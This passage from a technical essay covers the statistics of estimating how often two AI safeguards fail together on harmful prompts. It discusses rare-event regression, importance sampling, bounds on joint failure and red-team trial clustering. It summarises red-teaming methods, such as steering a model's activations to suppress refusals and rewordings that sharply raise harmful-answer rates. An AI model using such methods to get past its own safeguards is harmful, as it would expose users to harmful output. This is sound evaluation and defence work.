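Logistic regression can adjust for other things that affect failure, such as the type of attack. It models the log odds that the second safeguard fails as a sum of terms, one for whether the first has failed and others for the attack's features. The coefficient on the first safeguard's failure is then a log odds ratio for attacks with the same features. This requires the further assumption that the terms add in this way, so that, for instance, the odds ratio is the same for every type of attack.

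King and Zeng use the model's variance formula to show why events matter more than non-events. A trial with failure probability π contributes information in proportion to π(1 − π), which is 0.0099 when π is 1% and 0.21 when π is 30%. One trial of an attack that succeeds 30% of the time gives about as much information as 21 trials of one that succeeds 1% of the time (calculated). Their data covered 303,814 pairs of countries in particular years, of which 1,042 were at war. They argue that researchers could leave out nearly 300,000 of the peaceful pairs with little effect on the conclusions.

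In *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, Wang (2020) let the event rate fall towards zero while the number of events kept growing, and proved that the variance of the estimates then shrinks in proportion to one over the number of events. The usual theory holds the event rate fixed as the sample grows, so the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In Wang's setting, dropping most non-events does not increase the variance in the limit, as long as those that remain still greatly outnumber the events.

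With two safeguards, the number of events overstates how much the data can show about dependence. In the independent example with 80,000 trials, the second safeguard fails 800 times, but the first also fails on only eight of those trials. Wang's formula accounts for this because it includes how often the explanatory variable takes each value. It gives the log odds ratio a variance of 1/(800 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 0.126, almost the same as the 0.128 from Woolf's formula (calculated). Using regression therefore doesn't make up for the shortage of joint failures. The theorem also requires the number of events to grow without limit, so it doesn't help an evaluator whose table has an empty cell.

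Machine-learning practitioners often copy rare events until the data set looks balanced. Wang shows that this takes more computing and can make the estimates less precise. An evaluator who copied eight joint failures ten times would still have eight, and software that treated them as 80 would report an interval that is much too narrow.

King and Zeng also warn that estimated log odds tend to be too low when events are rare. In a simplified model, their approximation for the error is about −1/(2m) for m events, the same bias that Haldane's added half removes. With ten events, the estimated odds would be about 5% too low (calculated), making the safeguards look better than they are. A standard logistic model's predictions always average out to the observed event rate in the data used to fit it, so if the model understates the risk from some attacks, it must overstate the risk from others. King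 and Zeng's conclusion that logistic regression understates the probability of rare events therefore can't be true of every prediction.

Selecting by outcome is also useful when a feature of the attack takes a lot of work to record. Suppose the evaluator has run both safeguards on all 80,000 prompts and wants experts to label attacks by hand. The experts could label the 800 prompts on which the second safeguard failed and 3,200 of the others. This selection affects only the model's constant term, raising it by ln(24.75), or about 3.2, which the evaluator can subtract. King and Zeng prefer to weight the trials in most cases because weighting is less sensitive to a wrongly specified model, but Wang proves that the subtraction gives estimates at least as precise if the model is correct.

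Either way, the evaluator shouldn't discard data the full test has already recorded. Cain and Breslow (1988) studied medical surveys in which researchers know everyone's disease status and exposure but measure other variables only on a subsample. They found that analysing the subsample alone gives unbiased estimates of the exposure's effect but can be highly inefficient. In the safeguard example, the full test recorded 792 trials on which only the first safeguard failed, and the labelled subsample would contain about 32 of them.

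### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a deliberately skewed distribution and corrects for the skew. If p(x) is the probability of input x in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability in the test, each result gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated joint failure rate is the sum of the weights of the joint failures, divided by the number of trials. This estimate equals the true rate on average, provided the test can produce every input on which both safeguards might fail.

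Suppose that 2% of harmful prompts are hard, and that each safeguard fails on 30% of hard prompts and 0.4% of easy ones. Suppose also that the safeguards fail independently of each other within each group. Each safeguard then fails on about 1% of all prompts, and both fail on 0.18%, which is 18 times the rate expected if their failures were independent overall. In 2,000 ordinary trials, the evaluator would expect 3.6 joint failures, and the estimated joint failure rate would have a relative standard error of about 52%.

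If half of the 2,000 trials use hard prompts, the test should produce about 90 joint failures, nearly all on hard prompts. Each hard prompt has a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, so the weights of the joint failures add up to 3.6, and dividing by 2,000 still gives an estimate of 0.18%. The estimate's relative standard error falls to about 12%. An ordinary test would need more than 36,000 trials to match that. All of these figures are calculated.

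Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to language models' outputs. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when it gave only its most likely answer. To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes refusal less likely. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions.

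The weights become unstable if the unsafe version differs too much from the original. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the two versions' predictions for each word, or switched to the original after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. An evaluator could adapt the method to two output filters by counting the harmful answers that both filters miss. The method requires access to the model's parameters and a judge model that reliably identifies harmful answers.

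Their comparison had to leave out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful answer, since there was nothing to compare with, but the method matters most for these rarest failures. Each result also applies to only one wording of a request. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, an innocent rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%.

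Importance sampling gives badly wrong estimates when the test misses a region where failures occur. In the example with hard and easy prompts, suppose that another 0.1% of prompts are in a language that neither safeguard can process, so both always fail on them. The true joint failure rate is then about 0.28%. If the skewed test never draws a prompt in that language, it still gives an estimate of 0.18% with a standard error of 12%, and the omission can't be detected from the results.

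The usual protection is to keep part of the budget for ordinary sampling. The certification company DNV recommends this in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, which describes simulated tests of a car's cruise control and a drone. The tester uses an approximate model to find where failures are likely, samples heavily from that region and lightly from normal operation, and uses the weights to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate in normal use. In both tests, the limits were tighter than those from ordinary sampling.

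Including ordinary trials keeps the weights from growing without limit, but those trials may still miss the region. If a fifth of the 2,000 trials use ordinary prompts, the chance that any of those 400 is in the neglected language is only 33%, so two thirds of such tests would still give an estimate of about 0.18%. If one such prompt does appear, its weight is 5, and that trial alone raises the estimate by 0.25 percentage points (calculated). The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but a single test can be well off.

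A related method reaches rare failures in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often a prompt makes a model produce extremely long or repetitive text. They generated a batch of prompts, kept the fraction that produced the most severe behaviour, and made small random changes to those to create new ones. A new prompt stayed in the batch only if its result met the current severity threshold. Repeating this with stricter thresholds turns one small probability into a product of larger ones. If one prompt in ten passes at each of four stages, the final probability is one in 10,000.

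To use this method for joint failures, the evaluator would need a score from each safeguard, so that prompts on which both nearly fail count as progress. Two independent safeguards with 1% failure rates would usually produce no joint failure in 2,000 ordinary trials. With four stages of 500 trials, the evaluator could estimate the joint failure rate with a relative standard error of 27% at best (calculated). The real error would be larger, because the new prompts resemble those they came from. The search can also miss joint failures that have no near misses around them.

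All these methods need a known distribution of inputs. Eshra and colleagues point out that automated red-teaming finds severe failures by moving towards prompts that work, without keeping a record of how probable those prompts were. Their own prompts are strings of word fragments generated by a mathematical recipe, so they describe the prompts' probabilities as controlled reference measures, not as estimates for deployment. For attacks that people write by hand, nobody knows p(x) or q(x) for an individual prompt. The evaluator may at best know what share of real attacks belongs to each broad type, and must assume that the test prompts of each type are typical of that type.

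### Making the safeguards fail more often

A stress test also makes failures common, but it provides no weights to convert the results back to ordinary conditions. If two independent safeguards each fail 20% of the time under stress, about 310 trials are enough to estimate their odds ratio to within a factor of 2, compared with 82,000 when each fails 1% of the time (calculated). The evaluator then has to assume that some measure of dependence stays the same under ordinary conditions, and most would choose the odds ratio. The observed-to-expected ratio can't be used this way because it can never exceed 5 when both safeguards fail 20% of the time.

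The simplest way to stress the safeguards is to use harder prompts, such as attacks that have beaten similar safeguards. The results apply to the full range of prompts only if the two safeguards' failures overlap in the same way there as on hard prompts. In the example with hard and easy prompts, the two safeguards fail together 18 times as often as independence predicts over all prompts, but a test on hard prompts alone would show independent failures.

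Evaluators can also weaken the model that the safeguards surround. If one of the safeguards is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, a version with less of that training fails more often, and more harmful answers reach the output filter. Angell and colleagues use unsafe models that are weakened in this sense, but they weight their results to correct for the change. Without this weighting, the evaluator must assume that the filter catches the weaker model's harmful answers as easily as the stronger model's rare ones. A more capable model might write harmful answers that are harder to recognise.

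Loosening a threshold is the easiest way to make failures more common, because it needs no new trials. Many classifiers give each input a score and block it if the score is above a cut-off. If the evaluator has saved the scores from both safeguards, raising the cut-offs turns some successful blocks into failures, and the same 2,000 trials might then contain dozens of joint failures. The evaluator can repeat the count at several cut-offs to see whether the odds ratio changes as failures become rarer. To apply the result at the real cut-offs, the evaluator must still assume that inputs that only just trigger a safeguard resemble those that get past it. The method also requires scores, which a filter made of fixed rules doesn't produce. Deleting some of the filter's rules would make it fail more often, but the failures it shared with the other safeguard would then depend on which rules were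 deleted.

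## The case for bounding joint failure without estimating dependence

A developer may not need to estimate dependence to decide whether to deploy. The developer wants to know the joint failure rate, which is the fraction of attacks that will get past both safeguards. A pair of safeguards with more dependence can even be safer than a pair with less. If two safeguards each fail on 1% of attacks, and fail together ten times as often as independence predicts, the pair lets through 0.1% of attacks. Two independent safeguards that each fail on 5% let through 0.25%.

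### Limits that hold under any dependence

Two safeguards can't fail together more often than the better one fails, so the joint failure rate is at most the smaller of their separate failure rates, p₁ and p₂. It is also at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, but that number is negative when failures are rare, so the lower limit is zero. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The joint rate can equal either bound, depending on how the failures are related, so the bounds can't be tightened without further information. For two safeguards that each fail on 1% of trials, the joint failure rate can be anything from 0 to 1%, and the observed-to-expected ratio anything from 0 to 100.

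That assumes the separate rates are known exactly. If the evaluator's only evidence is 20 failures in 2,000 trials of that safeguard, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1.45% (calculated), and the same limit applies to joint failure.

One objection to this worst case is that it gives the second safeguard no credit. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) raise it in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* for chains of AI agents in which every agent must succeed. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, the only guarantee that holds under any dependence is that all four succeed at least 0% of the time, a number the paper calls "right and useless". The objection is fair when the evaluator knows only the separate failure rates, but running both safeguards on the same inputs supplies the missing information about joint failure.

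### What paired trials add

In the running example, each safeguard failed on 20 of 2,000 trials and they never failed together. The upper limits on the joint failure rate are then (calculated):

| Basis for the limit | Upper limit on joint failure |
|---|---|
| Separate rates of 1%, any dependence | 1% |
| 2,000 paired trials with no joint failure (95% limit) | 0.15% |
| Separate rates of 1%, independence assumed | 0.01% |

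The middle row is the exact limit that the rule of three approximates. This limit holds under any dependence, provided the trials are independent random draws from the attacks expected in use. It also lets us credit the second safeguard with cutting the failure rate more than sixfold. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise use the exact interval whenever all the components have run on the same tasks.

The credit an evaluator can give the second safeguard depends on the length of the test. If each safeguard fails on 1% of inputs, it takes about 300 paired trials without a joint failure just to match the 1% limit from the separate rates, and about 30,000 to reach the 0.01% that independence would give. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* calls this the black-box approach, because it ignores that the system has two parts, and warns that it is severely limited when the target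 failure rate is very small. The limitation is tolerable for AI safeguards that each fail on 1% of inputs, but at 0.1% each, the evaluator would need about 3,000 trials without a joint failure before giving the second safeguard any credit.

An evaluator who has tested three safeguards only in pairs can fit a model of their dependence to estimate how often all three fail, but the estimate can be too low. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example in which three components each fail 40% of the time and any two fail together 26.5% of the time. A standard model fitted to these figures puts the chance that all three fail at 20.4%. But the same figures are also consistent with the third component failing every time the other two do, which would make the chance 26.5% (both chances are calculated from their numbers). If 26.5% were the truth, more data on pairs would narrow the model's interval around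 20.4% without revealing the error, and the interval's coverage would fall towards zero as the sample grew. Three components can't all fail more often than any two of them do, so 26.5% is a safe upper limit that doesn't depend on a model.

### Why estimating dependence cannot tighten the bound

A short proof shows that, without a model, an evaluator can't get a tighter limit on joint failure by estimating the observed-to-expected ratio R from the paired trials and multiplying it by the separate rates.

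Let θ be the true joint failure rate, and suppose the separate rates p₁ and p₂ are known from other data. Then R = θ/(p₁p₂), where p₁p₂ is a constant. If a method gives an upper limit U for θ, then U/(p₁p₂) is an upper limit for R. Because θ ≤ U and R ≤ U/(p₁p₂) are equivalent, the two limits are correct in exactly the same tests and so have the same coverage. Conversely, any valid upper limit V for R gives a limit of p₁p₂V for θ, which the evaluator could have stated without mentioning dependence. In the example, dividing the upper limit of 0.15% for θ by 0.01% gives an upper limit of 15 for R.

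Knowing one safeguard's own failure rate can tighten the limit on joint failure slightly. If the first safeguard is known to fail on exactly 1% of inputs, the earlier 13.9% limit on the second's conditional failure rate caps the joint failure rate at 0.139%, rather than 0.150%. This gain comes from knowing more about the first safeguard. The limit on R improves by the same proportion, from 15 to 13.9.

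If the separate rates come from the same trials, the estimate of R adds nothing either, because multiplying it by the two estimated rates cancels to a/n, the observed joint failure rate. Multiplying upper limits gives a looser bound than the direct limit. With upper limits of 15 for R and 1.45% for each rate, the product is about 0.32%, twice the direct limit (calculated).

An estimate of dependence is useful when the evaluator applies it to conditions with no paired trials. Suppose each safeguard fails on 0.2% of a new type of attack, but nobody has tested the two together on it. The separate rates limit joint failure to 0.2%. If R is still at most 15, the limit drops to 0.006% (15 × 0.2% × 0.2%). The lower limit depends entirely on the assumption that R is no higher for the new attacks.

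### Choosing which safeguards to combine

Designers also object that a bound on one stack doesn't tell them which safeguards to put in the next one. If the candidate pairs have already run on the same inputs, designers can rank them by their joint failures without computing a correlation. Yang's counts of 29 joint misses for two judges and 7 for the rule filter and a judge are enough to choose between those pairs.

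Dependence matters more for pairs that nobody has tested, because the designer needs to know what makes failures overlap. Bhardwaj and colleagues studied this by varying the models used in 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents used the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. Using two different models reduced this overlap significantly, but choosing them from different vendors made no significant further difference. The study tested agents doing tasks rather than safeguards blocking attacks, so its results are a reason to try different models first, but the chosen pair still needs testing.

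Estimating dependence can also help show how to improve a stack. A joint failure rate of 0.1% could come from two independent safeguards that each fail about 3.2% of the time, or from two that each fail 1% of the time but fail together ten times as often as they would if independent. Improving either safeguard would help the first stack, while the second might gain more from replacing one safeguard with something built differently.

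After choosing a pair, the evaluator should compute the bound from fresh trials. If ten pairs all have a true joint failure rate at the developer's threshold, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 40% (calculated). A designer who picked that pair would be reporting a result that was due to luck.

### Inflating each rate and multiplying

When direct testing would take too long, engineers sometimes multiply deliberately pessimistic estimates of the separate failure rates. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe a case from discussions with engineers involved in licensing a protection system with two software channels. The system had to fail no more than once in a million demands. The engineers claimed failure rates of 1 in 10,000 for one channel and 1 in 100 for the other,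 and multiplied them. They believed both figures were pessimistic enough to outweigh any modest dependence.

If each true rate is a third of the claimed one, the product of the claimed rates is nine times the product of the true rates, so it remains a valid upper limit on joint failure as long as R is at most 9. But nobody has checked R. For safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, R could be as high as 100, and covering that would require claiming a 10% failure rate for each. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that the engineers were trading pessimism about one quantity against optimism about a quite different one, without quantifying either.

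In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also call the multiplication argument simplistic. They have little doubt that diverse components usually make a system more reliable, but they see no feasible way to validate that failures are independent, because some situations are hard for every component. They still think evaluators can establish modest confidence in independence.

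One kind of product is a valid upper bound on the probability of joint failure. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, describe systems in which one channel is simple enough that it may be perfect. If that channel is perfect, the system never fails. If it isn't, then in the worst case it fails whenever the other channel does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the other channel's failure rate times the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. This bound doesn't help in the running example because both safeguards have already failed 20 times, so neither can be perfect.

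### Not worse than independence

Littlewood and Povyakalo formalize the engineers' reasoning with one belief about dependence. The assessor states a probability that failures are "not worse than independent", meaning that the joint failure rate is no greater than p₁p₂. The remaining probability, d, is the assessor's doubt. The belief covers a range because independence is a single point on a continuous scale, and someone can reasonably be 90% sure that R is at most 1 but hardly that it is exactly 1.

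Many prior distributions fit this belief, and the method looks for the most pessimistic. The separate rates are treated as known, so the joint failure rate certainly can't exceed the smaller one. Before any testing, the worst case puts probability 1 − d on a joint failure rate of p₁p₂ and probability d on the smaller separate rate. The assessor's probability that the system fails on the next demand is the mean of that distribution:

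(1 − d) × p₁p₂ + d × min(p₁, p₂)

In the worked example, each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the doubt is 10%, so the probability of joint failure is about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it due to the doubt.

Testing then reduces the bound. A system with joint failure rate z gets through N demands without failing with probability (1 − z)ᴺ, so a test with no failures counts most heavily against high rates. The worst place for the doubt is no longer the smaller separate rate, because a system that bad would probably have failed during the test. It is the value of z that maximizes the mean after the test:

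[(1 − d) × p₁p₂ × (1 − p₁p₂)ᴺ + d × z × (1 − z)ᴺ] / [(1 − d) × (1 − p₁p₂)ᴺ + d × (1 − z)ᴺ]

After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the worst z in the example is 0.00054. The doubt falls from 10% to 3.65%, and the bound is 2.06 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 48,000.

That figure is a bound on an average, not a 95% limit. Littlewood and Povyakalo warn that many assessors might find their worst-case distribution too optimistic because it has no probability above z. Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that such methods are conservative only for a particular claim, since a different claim has a different worst-case prior. For a 95% limit, the worst-case prior puts the doubt just above the limit.

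Applying both versions to two safeguards with known failure rates of 1%, tested 2,000 times without a joint failure, gives (calculated):

| Doubt | Bound on the mean before testing | Bound on the mean after testing | 95% limit after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| 10% | 0.109% | 0.012% | 0.047% |
| 50% | 0.505% | 0.024% | 0.157% |

With a doubt of 1%, the assessor has more or less assumed independence, so the limit is close to the one independence gives. With a doubt of 50%, the 95% limit is slightly higher than the 0.15% that the trials give with no prior belief, although the two limits have different interpretations. The method therefore helps only an assessor who has good reason to think the failures are not positively dependent.

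### Where the doubt comes from

Critics can fairly ask what would justify a belief in independence. Butler and Finelli considered subjective arguments too weak to support independence as an axiom. Littlewood and Povyakalo reply that experts already make such judgments, and that engineers and regulators they spoke to were willing to put numbers on their confidence in independence. But they admit that turning a system's design details into a probability may not be easy.

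The only data they offer are from Knight and Leveson's experiment. A test failed to reject "not worse than independence" for 139 of the 162 pairs of programs, which they convert to a doubt of 14%. That figure is too low, because in 72 of those pairs at least one program never failed, so the test could not have found an excess of joint failures. All 23 rejections came from the other 90 pairs, a rejection rate of 26% (calculated). The doubt should probably be larger still for two AI safeguards that rely on similar language models.

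A single joint failure can also raise the bound sharply. Suppose the two safeguards with 1% failure rates fail together once in the 2,000 trials. The most pessimistic prior now puts the assessor's 90% belief on a joint failure rate of exactly zero, which the observed failure rules out. Only the remaining 10% of belief still counts, and the bound rises to 1%, while the ordinary exact 95% limit is 0.24% (calculated). Salako and Muhammad prove a similar result for a single program and recommend stating beliefs about more ranges of the failure rate. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how best to obtain even these partial beliefs from evidence.

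Littlewood and Povyakalo think their method may be most useful for challenging other people's claims. A regulator can work backwards from a claim to find the largest doubt compatible with it. If each channel fails once in 10,000 demands and the developer claims one system failure in a million, the doubt can be at most 2.6% after 10,000 demands without a system failure, and 23% after 100,000. The licensing engineers' own figures meet the one-in-a-million target only if there is no doubt, because 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 100 is already 1 in a million. With any doubt, the bound stays above the target however long the test runs.

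## Whether red-team attempts count as independent trials

Every sample size and limit so far assumes that trials are independent random draws and that the evaluator records each outcome correctly. Red-team data often violate both assumptions. Testers tend to write many variants of the same attack, and a language model, which can make mistakes, usually decides whether an attack succeeded. Even with independent trials and perfect labels, failures would coincide more often than by chance because some prompts are harder than others for every safeguard.

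### Hard prompts make failures coincide

The standard model of shared difficulty comes from N-version programming. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programs that different people wrote independently to the same specification. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of these programs that fail on x. Later writers call this the input's difficulty.

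If an evaluator picks two programs at random, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs expected in use gives

joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The second step follows from the definition of variance. The average of θ is the failure rate of a typical program, so its square is the joint failure rate that independence predicts. The actual joint failure rate exceeds this prediction by the variance of θ, the difficulty of an input. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if all inputs that occur in practice are equally difficult.

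They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If one condition is chosen at random for both coins, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected under independence. The difference is small because tails are common. Dividing the formula by the squared average shows that the observed-to-expected ratio is 1 plus the variance divided by the squared average, so the same variance raises the ratio far more when failures are rare.

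Suppose 90% of prompts defeat each safeguard 0.1% of the time, and the other 10% defeat it 9.1% of the time. Each safeguard then fails on 1% of prompts overall, so both would fail together on 0.01% if their failures were independent. But the failure probability varies across prompts with a variance of 0.000729, which adds 0.073 percentage points to the joint failure rate. That rate is therefore 0.083%, about eight times the rate under independence (calculated), even though the failures are independent within each group of prompts.

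The excess can be much larger. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they made up a distribution they considered reasonable. In it, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails about once in 5,000 inputs, yet two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent (calculated from their figures). Eckhardt and Lee found that a majority-vote system would need 17 such programs to keep its failure rate below one in a billion inputs, compared with five if the failures were independent.

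Their formula gives an average over randomly chosen pairs of programs, so two particular programs might still fail on entirely different inputs. AI safeguards also tend to be of different kinds, and a prompt that is hard for a rule filter may be easy for a language model judge. Each safeguard then has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance in the formula. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses this version for AI systems that write software and others that check it. The covariance is negative if prompts that are hard for one safeguard tend to be easy for the other, as a designer would hope, but it can't be negative if both difficulties rise with some common underlying difficulty.

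Improving both safeguards on the same prompts can also change how much their failures overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model of software diversity to programs under debugging. Testing makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

### The mix of prompts partly sets the answer

In the example with two groups, changing only the share of hard prompts gives the following results (calculated):

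| Share of hard prompts | Failure rate of each safeguard | Joint failure rate | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.19% | 0.0084% | 23 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.083% | 8.3 |
| 50% | 4.6% | 0.41% | 2.0 |
| 100% | 9.1% | 0.83% | 1 |

The safeguards are identical in every row, yet replacing 1% of the easy prompts with hard ones raises the ratio from 1 to 23. The ratio therefore depends on both the safeguards and the mix of prompts, so an evaluator who reports the ratio should also report the mix.

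For a developer estimating a stack's risk, shared difficulty is a real part of that risk, and the right mix of attacks is the one that attackers will use. Nobody knows that mix well. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

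A designer who wants to know whether two safeguards share a specific weakness should instead compare them on prompts of similar difficulty. In the example, the ratio is then 1 in each group, so difficulty accounts for all of the dependence. In real data, however, Nogueira and colleagues found more overlap among failures of AI-written programs when they looked only at edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. Either difficulty still varies a lot among edge cases, or the programs make the same mistakes on them. Many of the programs that Ron and colleagues tested also failed on the same inputs, which could be due to shared difficulty or to a common misreading of the specification.

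### Twenty variants of one attack

A different problem is that similar trials make a test less informative than its size suggests. Suppose a red team has 100 attack ideas and writes 20 variants of each, for 2,000 trials. If one variant gets past both safeguards, the other 19 probably have a better chance than usual of doing so. Joint failures then come in clumps, so their total varies more from test to test than it would with 2,000 unrelated attacks.

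The design effect measures this loss. For clusters of m trials it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the within-cluster correlation, meaning the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same cluster. The variance of an estimated rate grows by this factor, so dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size.

For rare events, ρ has a simple interpretation. If q is the overall joint failure rate and s is the chance that a variant of a successful attack also succeeds, then ρ = (s − q)/(1 − q), which is close to s when q is small. For 2,000 trials made up of 20 variants of each of 100 ideas (calculated):

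| Within-cluster correlation | Design effect | Effective number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 1,026 |
| 0.25 | 5.75 | 348 |
| 0.50 | 10.5 | 190 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 100 |

Writing more variants of the same ideas helps very little. If outcomes for variants of the same idea have a correlation of 0.25, the effective number of trials for 100 ideas can't exceed 100/0.25, or 400, however many variants the team writes. Doubling the number of ideas doubles the effective number of trials.

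Correlations this high occur in tests of language models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of the people that language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors on three benchmarks with and without a correction for clustering. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the corrected standard error was about three times as large, equivalent to a design effect of about nine. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the correlation for each test.

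For safeguards, the relevant correlation is among joint failures. Each safeguard's own failures may be more or less clustered than the joint failures, so the design effects may differ.

The design effect also depends on what counts as a trial, which published reports don't always make clear. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 harmful prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and judged all 1,640, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a failure rate per prompt, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not per response.

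Kaur takes a stricter view of attacks that adapt. If an expert makes a hundred attempts, using what each one reveals to plan the next, the whole campaign counts as one trial. To get a second trial, someone has to start over with no knowledge of the first campaign. This seems right for estimating how often such an expert gets through, but it means few red teams have more than a few dozen such trials.

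### A limit from 2,000 related trials

Clustering also weakens the conclusion from a test with no joint failure. With 2,000 independent trials, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the joint failure rate is 0.15%. A simple but questionable correction uses the effective number of trials in the same formula, which gives 0.86% for a correlation of 0.25 and 348 effective trials.

Kaur advises against this because the exact interval requires a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is only an approximation based on variance. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual count alongside an interval from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial. In the beta-binomial model, each attack idea has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The upper limit from this model for the example is 0.46% (calculated).

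The limit also depends on how success rates are assumed to vary across ideas. If most ideas never work and a few work about a quarter of the time, the correlation is still 0.25 but the limit is 0.76% (calculated). The effective-sample limit of 0.86% is therefore too cautious in this case, which is a less harmful error for a safety claim than being too lenient.

A more serious problem is that when a test has no joint failures, every trial has the same outcome, so the evaluator can't estimate how strongly joint failures cluster and has to take ρ from other tests or assume a value. The only way to avoid needing ρ is to count ideas instead of variants. If none of 100 randomly chosen ideas produces a joint failure in any of its 20 variants, the 95% upper limit on the share of ideas that would do so is 2.95%. The joint failure rate over all variants can't be higher than that share, so it has the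 same upper limit whatever the correlation. This limit is almost 20 times the one for 2,000 independent trials.

### Resampling whole attack ideas

When there are enough joint failures to estimate dependence, the evaluator can use the cluster bootstrap to get an interval without a variance formula. The evaluator draws 100 attack ideas at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all 20 variants of each idea with the outcomes for both safeguards. The evaluator then puts these trials in a new two-by-two table and calculates the observed-to-expected ratio. After repeating this several thousand times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the ratios as the interval.

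Resampling individual trials breaks up the clusters and gives an interval that is too narrow. If a test has eight joint failures that all come from the same attack idea, about 37% of cluster resamples leave that idea out and contain no joint failures, so the interval reaches down to zero. If the eight came from eight different ideas, fewer than one resample in 4,000 would contain none (both figures are calculated). Eight joint failures are therefore enough to estimate the odds ratio to within a factor of two only if they come from unrelated attacks.

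The method can still give intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time on texts by different people, with a within-person correlation of about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, intervals from a cluster bootstrap covered the true rate 91.7% of the time instead of 95%. A hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples the texts within each person, raised coverage to 94.7%, though its intervals were too wide when there were only about three texts per person. An approximate interval based on the effective sample size did equally well after a further correction for the small number of people.

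Those simulations had errors on 10% of texts, so they provide little evidence about joint failures that occur once in a thousand trials. If a sample has no joint failures, every bootstrap resample also has none, and the interval runs from zero to zero. Anglin's versions of the bootstrap prevent this by adding an imaginary person with one success and one failure. In a table of rare failures, that addition would have the same drawback as adding a half to each cell.

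Clustering is less of a problem when comparing the failure rates of two safeguards tested on the same attacks. A hard attack idea raises both rates, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about comparing models on the same prompts, where applying the design effect would correct in the wrong direction.

### Label errors can create dependence

Suppose two independent safeguards each fail on 1% of harmful prompts, and 1 trial in 1,000 uses a harmless prompt mislabelled as harmful. Both safeguards correctly let the harmless prompt through, and the evaluator records a joint failure. In 100,000 trials, the evaluator would record 100 of these false joint failures and about 10 real ones. Each safeguard would appear to fail on 1.1% of trials, so independence would predict about 12 joint failures. The observed-to-expected ratio would be 9.1, entirely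 because 0.1% of the labels were wrong.

Such labelling errors matter more when the safeguards are better. If each safeguard fails on only 0.1% of harmful prompts and 0.1% of prompts are mislabelled, the ratio is about 250. If each fails on 1%, mislabelling one prompt in 10,000 nearly doubles the ratio (both figures are calculated).

Grading errors can instead make failures look less dependent than they are. Suppose two safeguards each fail on 1% of trials and fail together ten times as often as independence predicts. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of successful blocks as failures, independently for each safeguard, the ratio of measured joint failures to those expected under independence falls from 10 to 3.2 (calculated). The false failures rarely coincide, so they raise the joint failure rate proportionally less than each safeguard's own failure rate.

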